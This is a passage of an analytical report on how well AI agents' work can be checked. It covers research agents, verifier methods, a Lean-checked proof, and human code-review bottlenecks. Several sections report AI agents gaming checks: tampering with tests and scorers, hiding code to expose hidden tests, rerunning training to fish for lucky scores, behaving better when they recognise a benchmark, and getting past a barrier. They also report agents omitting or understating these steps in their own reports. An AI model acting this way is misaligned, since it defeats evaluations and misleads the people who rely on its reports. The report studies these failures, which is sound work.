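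Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments.

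The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and wrote up the results. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the researchers had to fix only one such fault, in the harness. The original authors found a few minor results interesting but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

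The main problem was the agents' choice of evidence. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but discarded them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect unusual data, and when these failed, it argued that no such method could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap".

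Both agents had an imperfect check on their work, a separate reviewing agent that read each draft without seeing how it was produced. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

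The agents reported that their own reviewer still leaned towards rejection, so they had a correct signal that something was wrong but didn't know what to do about it. In BOBA-Bench, too, agents often failed to repair work after learning only that it was wrong. Better checks alone might therefore not have made these runs succeed.

The reviewer may also have been a worse check than it appears. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The actual reviewer usually called the drafts "Weak Rejects", while the human experts rejected them without doubt. Kirgis and colleagues think that a better-calibrated reviewer might have prompted the agents to change course. The reviewer also mixed the decisive faults with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

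Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't simply report failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it attempted the second question in OpenAI's own harness, so the original harness probably didn't cause the failures. The researchers didn't test Fable 5, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited.

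The same group had earlier used a similar harness with an older model, Opus 4.6, to build and release an iPhone app without help. Running an app reveals many of its faults, but a research paper can compile without errors and still not answer its question.

### Work that people already delegate without exact checks

Software may differ less from other knowledge work than this contrast suggests. Programmers use agents heavily even though much software has poor tests or none, and even good tests miss problems that maintainers care about. Partial checks and human review are evidently enough for this kind of use, though not for leaving an agent alone for days. Other professions could adopt agents in the same way, without waiting for anything as precise as a test suite.

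Delegation doesn't require an exact success criterion, since companies also employ people whose work nobody can score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that goals change during real projects, that people may disagree about whether the result is good, and that we struggle to judge human workers in the same situations. A sales director, for example, can keep the job for a year before anyone knows whether their plan worked.

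Trust in delegated knowledge work usually rests on something other than a checkable success criterion. An employer knows an employee's record, and a good employee asks when the instructions are unclear. Professionals can also lose money or their licence. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes how US courts have sanctioned lawyers who submitted citations invented by an AI, holding the lawyers responsible rather than the software. An agent can build up a record on similar tasks, and a harness can let it ask questions, but somebody else still has to bear the liability and will probably want to read a brief before it goes to court.

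The share of knowledge work that can be checked can also grow. Software companies now sell tools that check AI-drafted legal documents for accurate citations and consistent logic, which didn't exist before such drafting became common. Start-ups build imitation workplaces, with an email inbox and a Slack account, where developers can train agents on office tasks. If those workplaces score the agents' work automatically, some of that scoring could later be used to check real work.

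Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that building such an environment is a fixed cost, so it pays only if enough people do the same task. The same should be true of checks. Thousands of firms run payroll under the same tax rules and could share the cost of a program that checks it. One company's sales plan would need its own check, which might be out of date by the next plan.

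## Whether stronger models or more attempts remove the limit

A company that can't justify the cost of a check for its sales plan might hope to do without one by running the agent many times and keeping the best result, or by waiting for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and a perfect check recognises every success. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

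1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one correct result. With a perfect check to identify that result, a weaker model can therefore beat a single run of a model that is right 80% of the time.

An imperfect check puts a ceiling on this. Suppose the check accepts a share f of wrong attempts and never rejects a right one, and the harness stops at the first acceptance. By the earlier formula for accepted work, the first accepted attempt is then right with probability

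p / [p + (1 − p)f]

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts make the check more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted work more likely to be correct. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the chance of ending up with correct work is as follows.

| Wrong attempts accepted | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 88% | almost 100% |
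| 1 in 100 | 40% | 83% | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 52% | 53% |

With the worst of these checks, one run of a model that is right 60% of the time gives a better result than a hundred runs of the weaker model.

In practice, repeated attempts help less than the first formula implies, because some tasks are hard every time. In BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta found that GLM-5.3-Flash, a model anyone can download and run, completed 51% of chains per attempt. If all the chains had been equally hard, at least one of eight attempts would have succeeded on 99.7% of them, but the actual figure was 77.5%. That is still more than the 67% that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in one attempt, but identifying the successful attempt would require a check as good as the held-out tests. Eight attempts also need about 5,900 model calls, compared with 216 for one run of Opus 5.5, so the weaker model may not save money.

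### Choosing among attempts without an answer key

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Brown and colleagues (2024) and Snell and colleagues (2025). Repeated attempts made it more likely that at least one was correct, but voting and trained scoring models often failed to pick it out. Later studies of agents reached the same conclusion. Methods for code could use outside evidence, such as running generated tests or finding inputs on which two candidate programs behave differently.

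*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get finer-grained scores from a model that judges attempts at a task. Such a model usually gives each attempt a whole-number score, which left 27% of comparisons tied on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 5, the result is 4.4. They also use a 20-point scale, repeat each evaluation, and ask the model separately about the requirements, the output and any errors in the logs.

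One task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. The successful attempt compared the new query's output with the old one's on the real database, and the failed attempt did not. An ordinary judge using a five-point scale rated the successful attempt higher in 12 of 100 evaluations and tied the two in the other 88. The averaged 20-point score was higher for the successful attempt in 77 evaluations and for the failed attempt in 23. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have given it about 56 correct choices, so the averaged score's advantage is about 21 choices, much less than the gap between 77 and 12.

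On the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks per run. Letting the judge choose among five runs raised this to 86.5%, and a perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. The judge captured a little over a third of the possible gain, although it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older model than GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues took one attempt from each of three models. The judge's choices solved 78.2% of tasks, compared with 76.8% for the best single model and 84.4% for a perfect choice.

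They also suggest showing the judge's score during a run so that the user can stop an agent that is going wrong, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a scale of how steadily the score rises, where 1 means it rises at every step, successful runs reached 0.85 and failed runs 0.77. Because the score rises almost as steadily in failed runs, a user would have to look at how high it is rather than whether it is rising.

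VeriHarness gives the judge the task's source files as well as the attempts. One agent examines the claims on which the attempts disagree, and another looks for errors in the claims they share. In the paper's example, two attempts report a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third reports 120 million. The first agent finds that the 100 million comes from a draft that a later report replaced. The second finds that all three figures should be in euros. A fresh session then picks the best attempt and has it corrected. Zhang and colleagues tested VeriHarness on five benchmarks of professional work, such as legal memos, spreadsheets and code, using the same model to produce and check ten attempts at each task.

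Voting would have failed here, and it often fails in practice. When ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks in banking, consulting and law all gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

| Average score over five benchmarks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
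| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote of ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge with averaged scores | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| VeriHarness, choosing only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Choosing with VeriHarness captured less than a third of the gain from a perfect choice. A judge with the same files but without the two-part procedure gained about half as much as VeriHarness, so access to the evidence wasn't enough to match it.

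Most of the lead that Flash with VeriHarness has in the table over a single attempt by Opus 4.8 comes from APEX-Agents, the benchmark of banking, consulting and law, where Flash already did better than Opus in one attempt. On the other four benchmarks both average about 53, so the lighter model, with ten attempts and a careful check, matched one attempt by the stronger model. The ten attempts cost roughly $4 each, or $40 per task before any checking.

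More attempts helped least when they all made the same mistake. On APEX-Agents tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, choosing among them gained 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 where the answers differed. In about 70% of the shared errors that the second agent missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the error was in a later step.

Zhang and colleagues let the model write its own instructions for the checker, based on graded failures on practice tasks. This raised its score on other APEX-Agents tasks by 11 points, more than instructions written by people did. The model didn't change, so checking can improve without a new model, but the method requires an answer key for the practice tasks.

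### A conjecture proved on the third day

Mathematics comes closest to the perfect check in the first formula. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in quantum computing theory. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and completed a proof on the third day of its run. It later improved the result twice. The proof checker Lean accepted both the first proof and the final version.

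The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a long random string of bits. Researchers already knew that if a quantum computer reads the string T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree of at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives this example with four bits:

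f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02, and that of x₃ is 0.01.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit must have a sizeable influence on it, however long the string is. If so, an ordinary computer could keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial hardly varies, and then predict the quantum computer's probable answer. The number of reads would grow only as a fixed power of T, so on most random strings a quantum computer couldn't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

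Aaronson believed the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture before understanding it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had already gone through it (*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026). Human review alone had been less dependable. An earlier attempted proof, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong. People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the conjecture, but that is much less work than checking the proof. Lean can also check each intermediate result separately, so an agent can build on the previous day's work without inheriting logical errors.

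This is the strongest case for the argument from checks, because a false pass was nearly impossible and the run lasted for days. It is also a strong case for ability, because mathematicians had used Lean for years while the conjecture stayed open. Aaronson was surprised that the large set of results OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier didn't include the conjecture, and he assumed the company had tried it. If so, a system with access to the same proof checker had failed. Aaronson doesn't know how much of PSI's success came from its harness and how much from the model.

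Mathematicians can rely on a theorem with a Lean certificate immediately, even if nobody has understood its proof. The OpenAI release contained 372 results, and Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Only some of the results came with Lean certificates, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Mathematicians can't rely on the uncertified results until somebody has worked through the proofs.

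### When agents could measure their progress and still fell short

An agent can have a good measure of success and still lack the ideas needed to raise its score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to invent a new way to further train a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to compare against. The researchers then compared the results with a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper the models had never seen. That method trains a model on explanations of why its attempts failed, such as error messages, instead of only on a score.

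GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Owen and Bye report no improvement from Claude Fable 5's method. A more generous assessment puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 35%, but its method made training much slower, which the 15% figure accounts for by comparing scores after similar amounts of time. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's gain seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to.

The score was also misleading. Both agents reran almost identical training runs, which made a good result by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above it on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its report. More attempts with a noisy check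 thus produced a false gain, and a person had to read the logs to find it.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training, but neither matched the original paper's result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Both agents had a score to measure their progress and probably knew the idea, so implementing it must also have been difficult.

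This is an early result from a single research problem, and agents do better on some narrower ones. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one processor. Fable 5 beat the previous record, though it also gamed the rules. The contest had a very well-defined goal, and people had put some effort into it but hadn't competed especially hard, so easy improvements may have remained.

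### What better models change

A capable enough model may not need a good check, and results from Anthropic's recent models support this view. Each new version of Opus completed more of the unchecked chains in BOBA-Bench than the last. In Rajasekaran's experiments, an evaluator was worth its cost with one model but unnecessary on builds that the next model could do reliably alone. Stronger models also solved far more of MirrorCode's tasks, though every model had the same tests.

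From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the chance of a first mistake fell from about 6% to 3% per request. At those rates, an agent has a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after about 11 and 23 requests, respectively. A rate of 0.3% would extend this to about 230 requests. Any error rate above zero leaves some limit, but an owner whose projects never exceed 50 requests would hardly notice a limit of several hundred.

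Choosing among attempts is still useful with better models. Cuadron and Gupta's figures show how many more chains each model would have completed with a perfect choice among eight attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Perfect choice of eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 60.0% | 20.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 82.9% | 21.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 83.9% | 17.2 points |

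Opus 5 was much better than Opus 4.8, but always choosing the best attempt would have improved its results just as much. This gain was slightly smaller for Opus 5.5, mainly because single attempts improved while the result with perfect selection barely changed. Opus 5.5 failed 16% of chains in all eight attempts, so choosing among the attempts couldn't have helped with those.

### Whether checks wear out

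*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed check stays useful as models improve. A check can become uninformative because every attempt passes it, or the model can learn to exploit the check's weaknesses. The Qwen Team concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

The team's own experience shows that rebuilding works and why it has to continue. The team removed later changes from its training projects' histories, where a model might find the published fix, and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. After this, the crudest tricks didn't seem to help. Attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests succeeded 47% of the time, and those in which it tampered with the scoring software 41%, compared with 60% for all attempts, though the gap may partly reflect agents tampering when they were already in trouble. But the behaviour monitor found that looking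 up an existing solution still helped. According to the team, preparing the environment can't eliminate such shortcuts, because they depend on where the model looks for information.

The argument is about training, which rewards each successful exploit and makes it more likely next time. A model doesn't change this way during a run, so an agent's use of a company's test suite doesn't by itself make the suite less reliable. The suite may still become less reliable when the company switches to a model that is better at finding weaknesses, or when the harness makes hundreds of attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. A sudoku checker, by contrast, doesn't need rebuilding no matter how good the solver gets. The claim therefore holds for checks with exploitable weaknesses, which include most test suites and judging models, but it hardly applies to Lean.

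Stronger models don't always game checks less often. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. METR notes that the wording of the harness's prompts can affect the cheating rate.

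Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less in tests than Opus 5.5, but this may be weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that it cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one test environment, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

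### Wishes that nobody stated

Greater ability may never stop an agent from sometimes guessing wrong about what a user wants. Suppose everything the agent can read about a project is consistent with two different goals, and 70% of the people who would write such a request want the first. Even the best possible agent would choose the first and be wrong 30% of the time. Tests it writes itself won't catch the error, because they rest on the same guess. Over a long project, wrong guesses add up just as unchecked mistakes do.

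A better model could guess more of what the owner wants, or ask. Many unstated wishes are common knowledge. In Philipp's project, the specification for the secure login software didn't give the order of two fields, but anyone who wanted such software would want it to connect to existing servers. A more capable agent might have realised this and tested its work against OpenSSH without being told to. It could also learn an owner's habits from earlier projects, or list the doubtful choices and ask about them before starting.

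Asking the owner at the start helps a great deal when the owner knows the answer, but the run still depends on a person. Asking fails when the owner can't state an expectation until a result violates it, which the Qwen Team says is true of many expectations. For example, an owner who has never thought about how a shop should handle a half-cancelled order can't settle that in advance. The agent could show two versions and let the owner choose, but then the run has to wait.

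In about one in six failed requests in BOBA-Bench, the tests apparently didn't match the instructions, so the agent couldn't have known what the tests required. The other failures involved stated requirements, so a better model or an external check could have prevented them. Unstated requirements probably account for a larger share of failures in ordinary work, because models had checked the benchmark's instructions for gaps. Nobody seems to have measured whether newer models guess unstated requirements more accurately or ask better questions.

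### What would count as evidence for each side

If better models are removing the limit, the benefit of an external check should shrink with each release. The difference in success rate between one attempt and the best of eight should approach zero, and unchecked chains of a hundred requests should succeed nearly as often as checked ones. Agents reviewing finished work without an answer key should score well above the 53% in BOBA-Bench. Owners who write the same brief instructions as before should complain less often that an agent misunderstood them.

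If checks remain the limit on long runs, a new model should gain about as much from a good check as the old one did, even though it outperforms the old one when neither has a check. Its remaining mistakes should increasingly involve requirements that nobody wrote down. Scores on visible tests should keep rising faster than scores on held-out tests, and monitors should keep finding new exploits after developers block the old ones.

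First mistakes fell between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, which supports the first view. The second view has support too, because Opus 5.5 could still have gained 17 points from a perfect choice. Neither comparison covers more than 20 requests. A more direct test would be to give an older and a newer model the same projects of a hundred requests or more, with and without an external check, and measure whether the check helps the newer model less.

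## How human review limits the number of agents in use

When no automated check is good enough, a person has to decide whether to accept an agent's work. A company can run as many agents as it can pay for, but each reviewer has limited time, so the longer each review takes, the fewer agents one person can keep busy.

### The reviewer's arithmetic

Suppose a person can spend H hours a day on review, and each finished run takes v hours to review. An agent that works around the clock in runs of L hours finishes 24/L runs a day, so N agents create 24Nv/L hours of review. Setting this equal to H gives the largest number of agents that one person can keep up with:

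N = HL/(24v)

Six hours of review a day, at one hour per run, is enough to review six runs. An agent working around the clock on two-hour runs could complete twelve, so it would have to stand idle half the time. If each run takes 24 hours, the same amount of review supports six agents. An hour is a plausible figure for an ordinary code change. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites research at Google in which engineers spent about 60 minutes on an average change between sending it for review and submitting it, although that was the time spent by the engineer who wrote the change, not the reviewer.

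Longer runs seem to solve the problem, but only because this example assumes that a day's work takes no longer to review than two hours' work. If review time grows in proportion to the length of the run, so that v = cL, the length cancels out:

N = H/(24c)

If every hour of agent work needs 15 minutes of review (c = 0.25), six hours of review cover 24 hours of work, or one agent running around the clock. This is true whether the agent's runs last two hours or two days. Cursor's migration, which still needed careful review after three weeks of work, is probably closer to this case.

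Review time may grow even faster than that. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, argues that the effort of oversight rises non-linearly as the work gets larger and the request gets vaguer. For example, if a four-hour run took an hour to review and doubling a run's length quadrupled its review time, an eight-hour run would take four hours to review. Six hours of review a day would then cover all the work of one agent running around the clock in four-hour runs, but only half the work of one doing eight-hour runs. Garousi draws on eight sources, seven of them opinions from practitioners, and doesn't measure how steep the rise is.

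Six hours of review a day is also an optimistic estimate. Garousi warns that constantly judging plausible alternatives tires engineers, and suggests fixed time windows for review. Engineers also spend some of their review time on the output of colleagues' agents. In the case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week.

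Longer runs therefore allow more agents only if each hour of work needs less review. A check can reduce review by rejecting bad runs before a person sees them. Suppose half of all 24-hour runs are wrong, and a check rejects 90% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The person then sees 55 of every 100 runs and can keep up with about 11 agents instead of six. If the check also settles enough questions to halve the time each remaining review takes, the number rises to about 22.

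The number of agents doesn't show how much work gets done. A faster model writes more code per hour, which raises c and lowers N, but the person can still review the same amount of code. A company would learn more by measuring accepted work per hour of review.

### What reviewers did when the volume tripled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this arithmetic. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

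| | Baseline | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that received no written human comment roughly quadrupled, as calculated from their share of the growing total.

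We would expect this if each person's capacity for detailed review is fixed. But it isn't proof, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without writing anything.

There was no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. Still, the company kept working after people stopped reviewing about a fifth of the changes, so some of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have replaced it well enough.

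The evidence from public projects is less clear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% and visible human involvement in only 16%. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. However, about a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's work.

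Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents, so agents may not be the cause.

Researchers also disagree about how much effort AI-written code takes to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took people 11.8% more rounds to review. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that many studies reach opposite conclusions from the same public dataset, depending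 on which agents and projects they include.

### More code without much more finished software

If review is a bottleneck, extra code should pile up before it becomes finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026) found this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 companies with data up to March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased the lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of tasks completed in Jira, a work-tracking program, showed no statistically significant rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

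Companies completed the same number of tasks after adopting agents, and the tasks do not seem to have become larger. Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no change. They attribute the lack of additional output to review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Reviewers therefore seem to have received more drafts and worse ones.

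Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, suggested other explanations for a similar result in an earlier version of the study. Engineers may have used the time they saved for more testing or for cleaning up old code, and it may be too early for the benefits to show.

The loss looks larger in research that follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. According to Bhati, moving from no AI to autonomous agents raised commits (saved code changes) by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value near zero means neither is of much use without the other.

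A standard formula for combining two inputs shows what 0.25 implies. If A is AI effort, B is human effort and both have equal weight, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½B⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If A and B both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the AI effort raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26% unless people also do more. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights would produce a ceiling.

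Human effort in this calculation includes much more than review. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, points out that software also has to wait for product decisions, legal compliance and release procedures. Demand may be another limit, since Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use. A perfect check would remove only part of this gap.

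In University of Chicago research reported by LeadDev, companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in the number reverted soon after. The study compared 24 companies that used the agent with eight that didn't. Its findings don't necessarily conflict with Chen and Stratton's result, because the companies they studied also produced more pull requests without completing noticeably more tasks.

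### What Anthropic's code figures count

Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 describes growth on a different scale. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives the figures from an amended version of the filing. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. In the third quarter, engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

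These figures show that human review doesn't set a fixed limit on how much code a company can add. They also make it very unlikely that people at Anthropic read all of their company's new code as closely as before. If an engineer spent one hour a day reviewing code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same pace would take 45 hours a day. An engineer who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing could read only 18% of it.

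However, the figures measure the amount of code, not its value. A thousand lines of tests, a copied function and an important new feature all add to the total. The figures don't show how many features reached customers, how much of the code Anthropic later replaced, or how many bugs it contained. Code volume also became a worse measure of effort once a model could write thousands of lines in minutes.

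The two figures may use different units. If both counted lines, and people wrote the remaining 10%, then even excluding Claude's lines, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much as in 2024. For people's own output to have stayed level, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. That is possible, since the filing gives only a lower bound, but "contributions" might also mean pull requests or something else.

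A measure of who directs the work gives a much lower figure. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in impressive numbers, but its own engineers also describe a bottleneck. O'Reilly reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security do.

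### When checking costs more than producing

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that the cost of automating tasks falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and models learn more. The cost of checking the results falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. Agents can therefore do more and more tasks that nobody can afford to check.

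The paper calls these tasks the "runaway risk zone" and predicts that companies will use agents for them anyway. Suppose a review costs $100, and skipping it causes an expected loss of $60 to the company and $200 to its customers. The review is worthwhile overall because it prevents $260 in expected losses, but skipping it saves the company $40 unless customers can make the company pay for their losses. This is why Catalini and colleagues want rules that make companies liable for the harm their agents cause.

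The paper also predicts that the supply of good reviewers will shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing simpler versions of it, so a company that gives all its junior work to agents will train fewer senior reviewers. Using AI to check AI could make up for the shortage, but the paper warns that models that miss the same errors would create false confidence.

The theory explains why companies might release work that nobody has properly checked, and the company that He and colleagues studied moved in that direction. But the effort of checking each piece of work is less fixed than the theory suggests, because one test suite can check many pieces. The theory fits best where each piece needs a fresh judgement. It is also hard to refute in the short run, because the damage it predicts would stay hidden at first, so a flat rate of reversed changes is compatible with it.

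### Ways to review less

In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produce. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over code review entirely. It cites as its most direct evidence that the share of SWE-bench problems agents can solve rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But judging a finished fix takes a different skill from fixing a bug, and much newer models were right only 53% of the time when they reviewed finished work in BOBA-Bench.

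Bhati suggests matching the amount of review to the risk, since insisting that a person read every line limits agents to the speed of the reviewers. A simple formula shows when a review pays for itself. Let e be the chance that the work is wrong, s the chance that the reviewer notices, D the damage if the fault gets through, w the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time and v the length of the review in hours. A review is worth its cost if

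e × s × D > w × v

If 5% of changes are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of the faults, and reviewing each change takes an hour that costs $100, review saves money only when a fault would cost more than about $3,300. Companies can skip review when a fault would cost little, or take steps to reduce that cost.

**Sampling** means reviewing only some of the work. If a person reads one run in ten, the arithmetic above allows 60 agents instead of six. This suits large numbers of similar changes, such as the same small update to 2,000 programs. If the person reads 59 randomly chosen changes and finds no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the changes are faulty. Lowering that limit to 1% requires reading 299 changes. Up to 100 of the 2,000 changes could still be faulty at the 5% limit, and up to 20 at the 1% limit, because sampling estimates the number of faults but doesn't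 remove those in unread changes. Sampling is therefore a poor choice when one fault could do serious harm. It also works poorly for a single large program, where a fault in one unread file may stop everything else from working.

**Reversible deployment** limits the damage from a faulty change by releasing it gradually and withdrawing it if it fails. Engineers call the first small release a canary. A fault that reaches 1% of users for an hour causes 1/2,400 as many user-hours of trouble as one that reaches everyone for a day. This works when faults show up quickly and the company can undo their effects. A crash or a sudden fall in completed purchases meets both conditions. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, and withdrawing the release doesn't recover leaked data. Gradual release still requires a way to detect faults, so it moves the check to after release and exposes some users to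 the failures.

**Limits on what an agent may change** help when the dangerous actions are easy to identify in advance. An agent that can edit a website's help pages but not its payment code can't charge customers twice. In the survey, 53% of developers restricted what agents could access, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 50% required extra human review for high-risk changes. The harness has to enforce such limits, because an agent may ignore an instruction or find a way around a weak barrier, as OpenAI's model did in the nanoGPT challenge. Limits don't help if the task requires the dangerous access, or if an allowed action causes the harm, such as putting a wrong dose in a help page about medicines. Approvals also take people's time. If an agent asks for too many, people may start granting them without looking, much as silent approvals grew at the company that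 He and colleagues studied.

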